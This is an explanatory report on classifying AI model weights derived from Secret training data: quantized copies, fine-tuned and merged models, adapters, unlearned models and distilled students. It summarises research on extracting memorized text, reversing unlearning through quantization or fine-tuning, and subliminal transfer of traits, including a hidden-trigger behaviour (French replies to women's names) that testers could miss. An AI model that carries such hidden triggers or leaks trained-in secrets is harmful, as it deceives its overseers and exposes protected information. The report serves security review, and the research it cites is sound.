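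A model quantized to 4 bits keeps most of its capability. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) describes 4-bit storage as "nearly free" with the best current methods. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, usually lost less than 4 percentage points on reasoning tests at 4 bits. Smaller models lost more, as did models at 3 bits.

At 2 bits, a copy's accuracy depends heavily on how engineers make it. With a standard conversion, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 4.80% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test. When the developers trained it to work at 2 bits, it solved 78.27%, according to *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026). *Beyond 4 bits* reports a 2-bit model that kept 90% of its 16-bit accuracy on question answering.

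Some apparent losses of capability come from the way a compressed model writes out its reasoning. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) found that 2-bit models often repeated themselves until they ran out of space. Interrupting these loops raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%. This fix used some 16-bit computation, so a thief with only the 2-bit file might not be able to apply it. Still, a reviewer should not conclude from one bad score that a classified capability is gone.

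Models lose memorized text more easily than capability. Sasi (2026), in *Bits and Memories*, gave Pythia models the first 32 tokens of passages they were known to have memorized and checked whether they produced the next 32 exactly. Sasi measured capability by how well the models predicted ordinary text. The table shows the share of its original performance that each model kept.

| Model size | Memorized text kept at 8 bits | Capability kept at 8 bits | Memorized text kept at 4 bits | Capability kept at 4 bits |
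|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 97.1% | 98.3% | 38.9% | 70.8% |
| 410 million | 97.1% | 98.9% | 27.3% | 57.9% |
| 1 billion | 99.5% | 99.7% | 71.8% | 95.9% |

Two other 4-bit methods left the largest model with 55% and 60% of its memorized passages. Sasi expects even more to survive in bigger models. The evidence for that trend is weak, since the share fell from the first model size to the second before rising at the third, and the final model in the example is 70 times larger than any Sasi tested. The exact-match test also misses partial leaks. At 4 bits, the 410-million-parameter model still got about 12 tokens right on average before its first mistake.

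A file is Secret if even one classified passage survives in it. If each of the final model's four known passages had an independent 72% chance of surviving, the 4-bit copy would have about a 0.6% chance of losing all four. Facts that a user can ask about in different words also tend to survive. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) tested factual recall in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and found no severe loss at 8 or 4 bits, and occasionally an improvement. Quantization can also bring back knowledge that developers had tried to remove, as Sasi notes from earlier research.

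Pruning shrinks a model by deleting weights or setting them to zero. Sasi cites research showing that it reduces memorization. Eichin and colleagues stopped a model from reciting memorized passages by altering a small set of influential weights, but they had to know which passages to target. Ordinary pruning does not target specific secrets, so a pruned copy should keep its parent's classification level unless an official decides otherwise. The same applies to copies quantized to 2 bits, since Sasi did not test memorized text below 4 bits.

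### How to mark the files

Nobody can mark weights portion by portion. For electronic information that can't be portion marked, 32 CFR part 2001 requires a warning against using it as a source for derivative classification and a contact for further guidance. A suitable label for the final model would be: "SECRET. Portions not marked. Do not use as a source for derivative classification. See the attached source list or contact the program security office."

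The 4-bit copy's "Derived From" line would normally name the final model, but the warning on that model's label forbids using it as a source. The safest solution is probably to write "Multiple Sources" and attach the list of Secret reports again. An entry in a classification guide would be simpler, because the classifier could cite the guide for every descendant.

The classification label should stay with the file. Many weights formats have a header that can hold text. If adding the markings would stop the file from working, the rules for media such as video allow another method. Engineers should add the label before computing the hash, because the label changes the file and therefore its hash. Any drive that holds the weights must also show the highest classification level of anything stored on it.

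When a file has several sources, its "Declassify On" line uses the longest period among them. If a report has no declassification instruction, the classifier counts 25 years from the report's date. A report that would clearly reveal a human intelligence source may instead be marked "50X1-HUM", which has no date and takes precedence over any ordinary declassification date. If even one of the 5,000 reports had that marking, the whole final model would have to carry it.

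Good logs can limit this effect. If the 5,000 reports entered training at an even rate, the checkpoint at step 13,000 had been trained on only about 625 of them. If the report marked 50X1-HUM entered at step 15,500, the checkpoints at steps 13,000, 14,000 and 15,000 can keep ordinary dates, while those from step 16,000 onward take the stricter marking.

Agencies may be able to treat recent checkpoints as working papers, which the rules define as material its creators expect to revise before finishing a product. Working papers need to be marked only with a date and the highest classification level of anything they contain. They must be fully marked after 180 days, or sooner if someone sends them outside the originating office or files them permanently. Each extra checkpoint gives an adversary another version to compare, so the agency should use the 180 days to decide which ones to destroy,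 subject to its records rules.

### The lineage record

A separate record for each file lets a later reviewer check the decision. The entries below are invented, with shortened hashes.

| Entry | Checkpoint at step 12,000 | Checkpoint at step 13,000 | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 3f9a… | b71c… | e05d… |
| Parent | Checkpoint at step 11,000 | 3f9a… | Final model, 90c2… |
| How it was made | 1,000 steps of training | 1,000 steps of training | Rounding to 4 bits |
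| Data used since the parent | Unclassified text | Unclassified text and reports 1 to 625 | None |
| Classified sources, including inherited ones | None | Reports 1 to 625 | Reports 1 to 5,000 |
| Level | Unclassified, unless compilation or another ground applies | Secret | Secret |
| Declassify on | Not applicable | June 30, 2049 | 50X1-HUM |

The record should also list the classifier's name, the software version, the optimizer, the location of any by-products and the test results. For contractors, eCFR's *Classification* also requires the company's name in the classification block. If the titles of the reports are classified, the record needs its own marking.

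A hash identifies a file but does not show which model it came from. If the record doesn't name the parent, engineers can compare the two models' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the weights point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) found values of at least 0.99 between seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Specialist models trained on far more data scored 0.20 to 0.60, so a low value does not rule out that one model came from the other. The comparison also revealed that two public checkpoints were unrelated, even though the difference between them looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update.

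## Classifying fine-tuned, adapted and merged models

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits adds no new information, but fine-tuning does, so the reviewer has to know whether a secret came from the original model or the new data. If engineers fine-tune an unclassified model on Secret reports, the reviewer needs to find out how much of the reports the new weights contain. If they fine-tune a Secret model on unclassified text, the reviewer needs to find out whether the new weights still contain the old secrets.

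### Training an unclassified model on classified data

Hospitals have much the same problem with patient records. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 inpatient records to help it suggest diagnoses, then prompted it with text from those records. An automatic tool detected 3,192 pieces of protected health information that the model had reproduced, including 901 names. When the researchers read 200 of the outputs themselves, they found 30 more identifiers and 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of drug use, that the tool had missed. An agency that searches a model's outputs only for code names would probably miss secrets too.

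Stopping training early only partly prevents memorization. In a related medical model, memorization had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TRAP* that memorization was greater with small datasets and high learning rates. It kept rising until training had lasted roughly ten times as long as the model needed to reach its best predictions on unseen text. Stopping at that best point removed much of the memorization, but it helped least with rare, unpredictable details in otherwise ordinary text, which would include the name of a covert source.

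Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also developed a way to reduce memorization. They split the data in half, train a reference model on one half, and penalize the main model whenever it gives a token much more probability than the reference model does. This brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model with little loss in performance. However, if reports in both halves name the same source, both models can learn the name and the penalty will not apply. Differential privacy has a similar weakness with repeated secrets.

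A model fine-tuned on Secret files should therefore start out Secret, however brief the training was.

### Training a classified model further on unclassified data

Memorized text fades with further training. Wei and colleagues saw this even with passages that had appeared 256 times in the training data. But how much fades varies widely, so an agency can't assume that enough unclassified training will remove the Secret reports from the final model.

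Li and colleagues tested Meditron, an open medical model, before and after fine-tuning on medical exam questions. On short prompts from clinical guidelines in its earlier training data, the model's rate of 50-token matches fell only from 8.85% to 7.90%. (These figures follow the paper's results table; its text reverses them.) Of the passages that at least one version reproduced, both reproduced between 50% and 87%, depending on the dataset and prompt length. In nine of ten comparisons, the fine-tuned version also produced passages that the original had not, so finding no reproduced passages in a parent model does not rule them out in a version fine-tuned from it.

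*In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports much more forgetting. A model that learned six sets of facts one after another kept only 19.3% of its original recall of the first set. When half of each later training set came from earlier ones, it kept 84.8%. Unclassified documents that repeat facts from the Secret reports could similarly keep those facts in the weights.

A fine-tuned model can retain facts that it fails to recall. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained models on invented biographies and then fine-tuned them on new people. In one setup, recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered although the model never saw them again, and then slowly declined. Early in fine-tuning, the model's internal representations of the old facts all shifted in the same direction, which hid the facts without erasing them. This shift shrank once the model had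 learned the new facts. Changes to the representations of individual facts accumulated more slowly and did lasting damage. A tester who sampled the model during the collapse would wrongly conclude that it had forgotten the facts.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a very simple case in which later training never erases a secret. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at zero, and the secret is either +1 or −1. Training on the secret once, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves the weight to +0.1 or −0.1. Each later harmless example pulls it a tenth of the way back to zero:

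weight after n harmless steps = ±0.1 × 0.9ⁿ

After 50 steps, the weight is about ±0.0005, so the model's prediction is almost zero, but the weight's sign still reveals the secret. This holds only in exact arithmetic. Real files store rounded numbers, and nobody knows how to recover a report from such faint traces in billions of weights. Still, the example shows why a change in behavior is weak evidence about what a file contains.

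Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text it memorized in earlier training. Liu and colleagues reported this for copyrighted books, with a headline figure of 85% to 90%. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, whereas researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The plot summaries in the prompts could also have supplied some of the wording. Cooper accepts that the longest passages are genuine and that fine-tuning can reveal earlier memorization.

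In control tests by Liu and colleagues, chance matches were well below the paper's results. When they fine-tuned models on one author and tested them on others, only 5.6% of the matched words were in runs of more than 50 words. The figure varied greatly between books, and in one model such runs covered 68.9% of *Coraline*. A reviewer can rely on these long passages but should disregard the 85% to 90% figure.

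The results depended heavily on the text used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which the models had almost certainly seen before, brought back about as much text as fine-tuning on a living author. Machine-generated stories brought back very little. Unclassified reports written in the same house style as the Secret ones might therefore be a particularly bad choice for trying to remove Secret material from a model. A version fine-tuned from the final model should stay Secret, however much unclassified text engineers add.

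### Keeping the secret in an adapter

An adapter offers a way to train on Secret reports without changing the base model. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, give the formula for the common low-rank kind:

W = W₀ + α × BA

W₀ is one of the base model's frozen tables of weights, with d rows and k columns. B (d by r) and A (r by k) are the adapter's two thin tables. Engineers choose the rank r, which is small, and α scales the correction, BA. Training adjusts only r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k.

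With a rank of 16, a table of 8,192 by 8,192 needs 16 × 16,384 = 262,144 numbers. If engineers adapt two such tables in each of a 70-billion-parameter model's 80 layers, the adapter has:

262,144 × 2 × 80 = about 41.9 million numbers

The adapter takes up about 84 megabytes and has 0.06% as many parameters as the base model. The base model's hash stays the same, which proves that the Secret training did not change it.

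Keeping a classified adapter separate from an unclassified base model closely resembles an arrangement that the rules prefer for documents. Under section 2.1(c) of the White House's order, derivative classifiers "shall, whenever practicable, use a classified addendum" when classified information is a small part of an otherwise unclassified document. Treating the base model as the document and the adapter as the addendum is an inference. An agency could train a separate adapter for each office, so that analysts working on Iraq never load the one trained on Chinese weapons, and could destroy one adapter without losing the others. The word "practicable" leaves room for an agency to train the whole model if an adapter performs much worse.

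Adapters also seem to memorize less. Wang and Li fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers and checked 1,000 generated samples for plagiarism. When each paper appeared 20 times, full fine-tuning of the smallest model led to paraphrased copying in more than half of the samples, while the rate for adapters was close to zero. But Wang and Li didn't prompt the models with passages from the papers, so an adversary who has part of a report might extract more.

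This adapter is also large enough to hold many reports. Morris and colleagues estimated that small models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and at that rate the adapter could store about 19 megabytes. Their estimate comes from whole models, so it is only a rough guide for adapters.

An adapter trained on Secret reports should be Secret even when engineers store it separately from the base model. If the base model is public, anyone who steals the adapter can download the base and run the two together. The adapter also isolates the change that the Secret training made to the weights, which an adversary with two full models would have to compute by subtracting one from the other.

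Engineers sometimes merge the adapter into the base to make the model run faster, which ends the separation. They calculate W once for each table and save the result as an ordinary 140 GB model, all of which is then Secret. The agency should keep the original base and adapter if it wants to use them separately again.

### The adapter in the example

The invented example reverses this arrangement, because the frozen base is the Secret final model. Even if the adapter is trained only on unclassified data, it learns to correct the final model's errors and could pick up traces of the Secret reports in the process.

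Testers have a useful control. The final model has the same design as the original open-weight model, so the adapter can run on either one. They try the same 1,000 passages as before, with these invented results:

| Version | Passages completed | Completed passages with classified content |
|---|---|---|
| Original open-weight model | 9 | 0 |
| Original model with the adapter | 10 | 0 |
| Final model | 31 | 4 |
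| Final model with the adapter | 36 | 6 |

The adapter makes two more classified passages extractable from the final model, but none from the original. Most likely, the final model's weights contain the passages and the adapter makes them easier to extract. The final model combined with the adapter is Secret. An agency can reasonably treat the adapter alone as unclassified on the training-data ground if no guide requires otherwise and the adapter's purpose does not reveal a classified mission. A cautious agency could keep it Secret, since the test may have missed something that works only with the final model's weights.

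The answer changes if the adapter's training data included Secret reports or answers from the final model. The adapter should then start out Secret.

### Averages of several models

The engineers in the example made the merged model by averaging the final model with another model of the same design:

merged weight = ½ × final weight + ½ × other weight

If a weight is 0.0234 in the final model and 0.0200 in the other, the merged weight is their average, 0.0217. Anyone who has the other model can double 0.0217 and subtract 0.0200 to get 0.0234. Repeating this for every weight recovers the final model with small rounding errors, which at 16 bits are much smaller than those in the 4-bit copy. If the other model is public, the merged model should therefore be Secret even if it never completes a classified passage in tests.

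If the adversary does not have the other model, recovery is harder. Suppose that both models started from the same open-weight model:

merged = original + ½ × (change in final model) + ½ × (change in other model)

Averaging halves the weight change from the Secret training, as halving α would in an adapter. This may stop the merged model from completing a passage. But the adversary can download the original model, subtract it from the merged one and double the difference, which restores the Secret change to full strength, mixed with the other model's change. The merged model should stay Secret until tests show whether a report can still be extracted from that mixture.

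Adding more models dilutes each one further. If a model makes up only 5% of an average, an adversary needs all the other models to recover it exactly, and the calculation multiplies any rounding errors by 20. Dilution and rounding don't reliably remove a secret, so the merged file should take the highest classification level of any model in it, and its source list should include the sources of every model.

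### Removing knowledge after training

Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge while leaving the rest of the model intact. If it worked reliably, an agency could remove the Secret reports from the final model and release the result.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Some used gradient ascent, which reverses the normal training step so that the model predicts the chosen text worse. Others used negative preference optimization, which treats the text as an example of a bad answer. Both approaches ruined the model when used alone, so four of the six methods added a constraint to preserve its other abilities, either by training on text it should keep or by holding its outputs close to the original model's.

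These four methods seemed to work until the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits. On average, the models had kept 21% of the knowledge the methods were meant to remove, and quantization raised this to 83%. The table shows how closely each model's continuations matched the novels, with 100 being a perfect match.

| Model | Before quantization | After 4-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
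| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, training on text to keep | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, matching original outputs | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Negative preference, training on text to keep | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| Negative preference, matching original outputs | 12.4 | 70.9 |

Unlearning methods that preserve a model's other abilities usually change each weight very little. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.0234 to 0.0210. If 4-bit quantization uses levels 0.01 apart, both values round to 0.02 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the levels are about 0.0006 apart, so the change remains. In the experiments, 8-bit models behaved much like the unrounded ones.

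Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by making larger changes to selected parts of the model, but the results depended heavily on the settings, and some of the model's abilities got worse. The problem was still common in 2026. *DurableUn* (2026) tested seven methods and found that storing the model in 4 bits restored the knowledge wherever a method had actually removed it. The method that removed knowledge best had the worst ratio of recovered to remaining knowledge, at 18.9.

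Several newer unlearning methods hold up much better under quantization. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a 4-bit model scored only 0.87 for matching the novels. Its score on questions about the news articles rose by 9.43 points to 28.80, still below the score of a model trained without them. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of forgotten material at 4 or 8 bits. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that forgetting survived better when an adapter made the changes. The method in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) became substantially more robust by perturbing only about 0.1% of the weights.

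Quantization is only one way to reverse unlearning. Reviewing earlier research in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. Anyone who obtains the weights can try this. An unlearned version of the final model should therefore stay Secret, even if it passes extraction tests at full precision and at 4 bits.

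### Leaving the data out from the start

Instead of removing knowledge from a model, developers can leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The models' other abilities did not suffer noticeably. When the researchers then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, the models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred.

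Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents from training data, using medicine as a harmless test subject. An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered, the unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth. An agency could do something similar with less effort, because its reports already have a marking on each paragraph. It could train only on the paragraphs marked (U), though it would still have to consider compilation.

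In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the claim that filtered models resist retraining. They took the models from O'Brien and colleagues and rescaled pairs of weight matrices that the models multiply together, multiplying one by 8 and dividing the other by 8. This leaves a model's answers unchanged but changes how quickly it learns. After 293 updates on biology questions, the rescaled filtered model answered 69.3% of its training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without rescaling. On new questions, the rescaled model scored 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. The test was much shorter than the original, but it suggests that the resistance came at least partly from the form of the weights and not from missing knowledge.

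That matters if the agency wants to hide a capability, because an adversary could train it back in from public sources. It matters much less if the secret is in the reports, because an adversary who can retrain the model on the Secret reports already has them. The analysis by Rosati and colleagues also supports filtering in this case, because the weights contain no information about an excluded document if the rest of the data is independent of it. But other documents may repeat the secret, so the agency has to exclude those too.

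*DETER* (2026) tests a different approach, which uses the unwanted text during training to make the subject harder to learn later. This would suit an agency poorly because it would expose the weights to the Secret reports.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it. This helps agencies because analysts on a classified network can supply Secret reports to a filtered model through retrieval-augmented generation.

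In the example, the agency can avoid training a model from scratch by returning to the checkpoint at step 12,000 and repeating the last 8,000 steps without the Secret reports. The new model's training data would not make it classified, and the training log would show that the reports were not used. If the checkpoint at step 12,000 is classified by compilation, engineers would have to start from an earlier one.

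### Who may lower a model's classification

People often speak of "declassifying" a model when they mean one of three different things.

| Action | When it applies | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a marking | The file never held the classified information that its marking implies | The order names no particular official. The office that marked the file can correct it, or a holder can challenge the marking |
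| Downgrading | The information still needs protection, but at a lower level | The official who first classified it, if still in that position, or a successor or supervisor, all of whom need original classification authority. Officials with written declassification authority may also decide |
| Declassification | The information no longer needs protection under the order | The same officials |

The first row's entry on who may correct a marking is partly an inference. The entries in the other two rows come from section 3.1 of the White House's order. The Director of National Intelligence can also downgrade or declassify information about intelligence sources and methods, after consulting the agency it came from. The director of ISOO can require an agency to declassify information it classified in violation of the order. Restricted Data has its own rules.

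A Secret label on the checkpoint at step 4,000 may be wrong, but an engineer who finds it should keep protecting the file while the office that applied the label checks the training log and the other grounds for classification. Classified information in the merged model remains classified even if someone forgets to finish marking the model.

An unlearned model is harder to classify. Marking it Unclassified after a report has been removed would be a finding that the file no longer contains the report, like a reviewer's finding about a redacted document. The report itself would stay classified. A derivative classifier can check a redacted document by reading it but cannot check a model that way, so the agency should reserve this decision for an official with declassification authority over the reports. At the Department of Defense, officials with original classification authority must be prepared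 to describe the specific damage to national security in writing if someone challenges their decisions.

Downgrading the reports themselves could lower the model's level, but only if officials downgrade every report that the model might contain. Suppose they declassify the reports behind all six passages that testers have extracted from the final model, with and without the adapter. The model would still be Secret, because it was trained on thousands of other Secret reports and nobody has shown that it no longer contains them.

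## Classifying a student trained on a classified model's outputs

The student in the invented example contains none of the final model's weights, so the reviewer cannot mark it Secret for the reason that applied to the 4-bit copy and the merged model. The agency trained the student, which has 8 billion parameters, on 2 million written answers. Because the agency did the training, the reviewer can consult records that would not exist if an outsider had trained the student without permission.

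Even if staff read every answer before training and found them all unclassified, the student may still be classified, depending on how engineers trained it and what is secret about the final model.

### Training on text or on probabilities

In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict their text. Training tries to reduce this number, called the loss:

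loss = −(log s₁ + log s₂ + … + log sₙ)

Here s₁ is the probability the student gives to the first token of the teacher's answer, s₂ is its probability for the second, and so on. This is ordinary fine-tuning on text that a model wrote.

At each step the teacher also computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and engineers who hold the model can train the student to match those probabilities instead. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, give the standard loss for one token position:

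loss = T² × the sum over all tokens i of tᵢ × log(tᵢ ÷ sᵢ)

The teacher's probability for token i is tᵢ and the student's is sᵢ. The loss is zero only when the two models agree on every token's probability. T is the temperature, which flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison. If the teacher gives one token 90% and another 10%, a temperature of 2 changes these to 75% and 25%, so the student learns more about the less likely token.

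The probabilities can contain information that the text does not. Suppose an answer places a meeting in Vienna, the public cover story, but the teacher gave "Minsk" a 20% probability because a Secret report places the meeting there. A reader would see only Vienna, but a student trained on the probabilities would also learn about Minsk.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports a similar result. The researchers gave teachers a preference for an animal and screened the training text for any mention of it. Words related to that animal were still among the teachers' ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as they were for the original model. When the researchers removed animal names from the probabilities, the students picked up much less of the preference.

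In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only probabilities, so the teacher has no answers to review. A review of answers can support an unclassified marking only if the student trained on text alone, as the student in the example did. A student trained on a Secret model's probabilities should start out marked Secret.

### The arguments for and against inheritance

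The argument for inheritance relies on the words "generating in new form" in the White House's order. The order defines a source document as one whose classified information is "incorporated, paraphrased, restated, or generated in new form into a new document." A document can be any recorded information, so the classified model can be the source document and the student can be the new one. The definition does not require the classified information to be human-readable at every stage in between. If one clerk enciphers a Secret report and another deciphers it, the result is Secret even though the message between them looked like random letters.

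The argument against a student model inheriting its teacher's classification is that the order covers only information "already classified", and the teacher's answers contained none. Likewise, notes taken at an unclassified lecture are unclassified even if the lecturer has read classified material.

*Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr et al., 2023) points out that, mathematically, a student cannot hold more sensitive information about the teacher's training data than the teacher's outputs did, although training may make that information easier to find. If the student can state a secret from the reports, the secret must have been in the answers, the questions or the student's starting weights. This narrows the dispute to whether someone reading the answers one at a time would have noticed it, which depends on the kind of secret.

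| What is secret | What reading each answer can catch | When the student inherits the classification |
|---|---|---|
| A fact, such as a source's name | Any answer that states the fact recognizably | When the student retains a fact that some answer disclosed |
| A capability, such as breaking the encryption on certain radios | Very little, since each worked solution may be harmless | When the student has the capability and a guide classifies it |
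| A relationship across many answers, such as the submarine's nine-day interval | Very little, since no single answer contains it | When the student can state the relationship and an official has classified it |

The argument against inheritance is stronger for a fact, provided that the review was accurate, but the argument for inheritance is stronger for a capability. If a guide covers the capability, a classifier can apply it without showing that any answer was classified. A student that learned from 2 million harmless practice ciphers could still be Secret if it can read the radio traffic.

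Classifying a relationship between individually unclassified answers requires a compilation decision. The order defines a compilation as "an aggregation of preexisting unclassified items of information", which fits a file of answers better than model weights. The student may also be able to use the relationship in ways that no answer showed. In *Connecting the Dots*, models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could compute its inverse.

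### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the argument against inheritance, which assumes that harmless answers teach only harmless things. The researchers told a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned student models on the rest. The students came to prefer the same animal.

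The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. A very small model shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. The base model's weights are (1, 1), and giving the teacher its trait changes them to (1.2, 1.1). On an unrelated input of (1, 2), the base model outputs 3.0 and the teacher outputs 3.4. A student that starts from the base model takes one training step to reduce this gap of 0.4, with a learning rate of 0.1:

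change in weights = 0.1 × 0.4 × (1, 2) = (0.04, 0.08)

The student's weights are now (1.04, 1.08). Both have moved toward the teacher's, even though the input was unrelated to the trait. According to Tang and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for larger networks under certain conditions. Models with different starting weights can store the same behavior differently, so a student that doesn't share the teacher's starting weights may learn to imitate its numbers without acquiring its other behaviors.

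Later researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student must share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. They compared students of biased teachers with control students whose teachers had no added preference.

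| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median increase in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that it comes from using low-rank adapters. In their tests, it disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues, however, produced it by training all the weights of a small model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect in some models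 but found essentially none in Ministral.

Skills can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a preference for owls. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 general questions, leaving out anything about letters or spelling. A student from the same base model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on letter counting after training on the text of those answers. They also tested a skill that the student lacked entirely, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network. That skill passed only when they trained the student on the teacher's probabilities. Even then, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's.

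A student can also inherit behavior that appears only under a hidden condition. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on number sequences, replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts and to none with men's names. Testers who did not know about the condition could easily miss the behavior.

Small trials may also miss a trait that appears at full scale. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 animal preferences. The intended animal gained more than every alternative in 2 of the 16 cases with 1,000 examples, and in 14 with 40,000. An agency that intends to train a student on 2 million answers should therefore test the student trained on all of them, not a pilot version.

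These experiments transferred preferences, habits and skills, not the text of a document or the name of a person. They are strong reasons to test a student for a classified capability, but much weaker reasons to think that it could learn the contents of a Secret report from answers about gardening. The student in the example also cannot share the final model's starting weights, because the two models differ in size. If engineers had instead made the student by deleting layers from the final model and retraining the rest, it would contain some of the final model's weights and should keep that model's classification.

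### How much memorized text reaches the student

Jagielski and colleagues used image classifiers and other small models to test whether a student reveals which examples its teacher trained on. Distillation reduced average leakage but gave many individual examples almost no protection. In one case, predictions on just ten other images were enough to tell, with 73% accuracy, whether a photograph of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training set. Most of the useful images had similar red hues but did not show birds.

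In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues studied the situation closest to the agency's. They trained language-model teachers on 5,500 private records and students on a separate 5,500 public ones. All six distillation methods they tried leaked information about which private records the teacher had used. Smaller students leaked less, and training on the teacher's own text was among the riskier methods. For 11.35% of the samples they examined, the student reproduced as many tokens as the teacher did, although that figure includes samples that neither model reproduced in full.

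Membership tests worked best on different kinds of task from those with the most memorization, so a reviewer cannot use a membership test in place of an extraction test.

Borkar and colleagues measured exact copying by giving each model 50 tokens from a training example and checking whether it produced the next 50. The students trained on the teacher's probabilities, and comparison models of the same size learned from the original text by ordinary fine-tuning.

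| Share of examples copied exactly | Qwen-3 | OLMo-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.26% | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.86% | 0.40% | 0.17% |
| Teacher | 3.45% | 8.90% | 0.33% |

Borkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss function. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes a small model to give high probability to the exact text, even where it cannot predict that text well. Training it to match the teacher's probabilities lets it assign that text a lower probability.

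The Pythia teacher had memorized 1,955 examples that the comparison model had not. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities inherited 18 of them, while one trained on the teacher's text inherited 50, although both students had the same overall rate of memorization. Training on text is therefore riskier for memorized passages, while training on probabilities is riskier for hidden skills and for alternatives that a reader never sees.

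In these experiments, the students' training material came from the same documents as the teacher's. For text-only training, the researchers prompted the teacher with the opening of each document. A student trained on answers to unrelated questions would have less opportunity to learn the documents' contents. However, *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (2025) found that translation students memorized 57% more of the original data than comparison models did, so a reviewer cannot assume that distillation always reduces memorization.

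A weak test can also miss what a student retains. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation in which only the teacher saw a confidential reference answer, and tried to identify which records had guided the training. The best existing tests had an average AUC of 0.614, close enough to the 0.5 expected from guessing that a reviewer might have been reassured. The paper's new method, which examines fresh text written by the student, averaged 0.875.

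### Using distillation to remove knowledge

Distilling a model after unlearning may remove a capability more durably than unlearning alone. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English and Korean, then used standard methods to suppress the Korean, but the models quickly relearned it with further training. When the researchers distilled a suppressed model into a student with random starting weights, the student relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen any. They found similar results for multiplication and division, although the benefit was smaller when the original unlearning had worked poorly.

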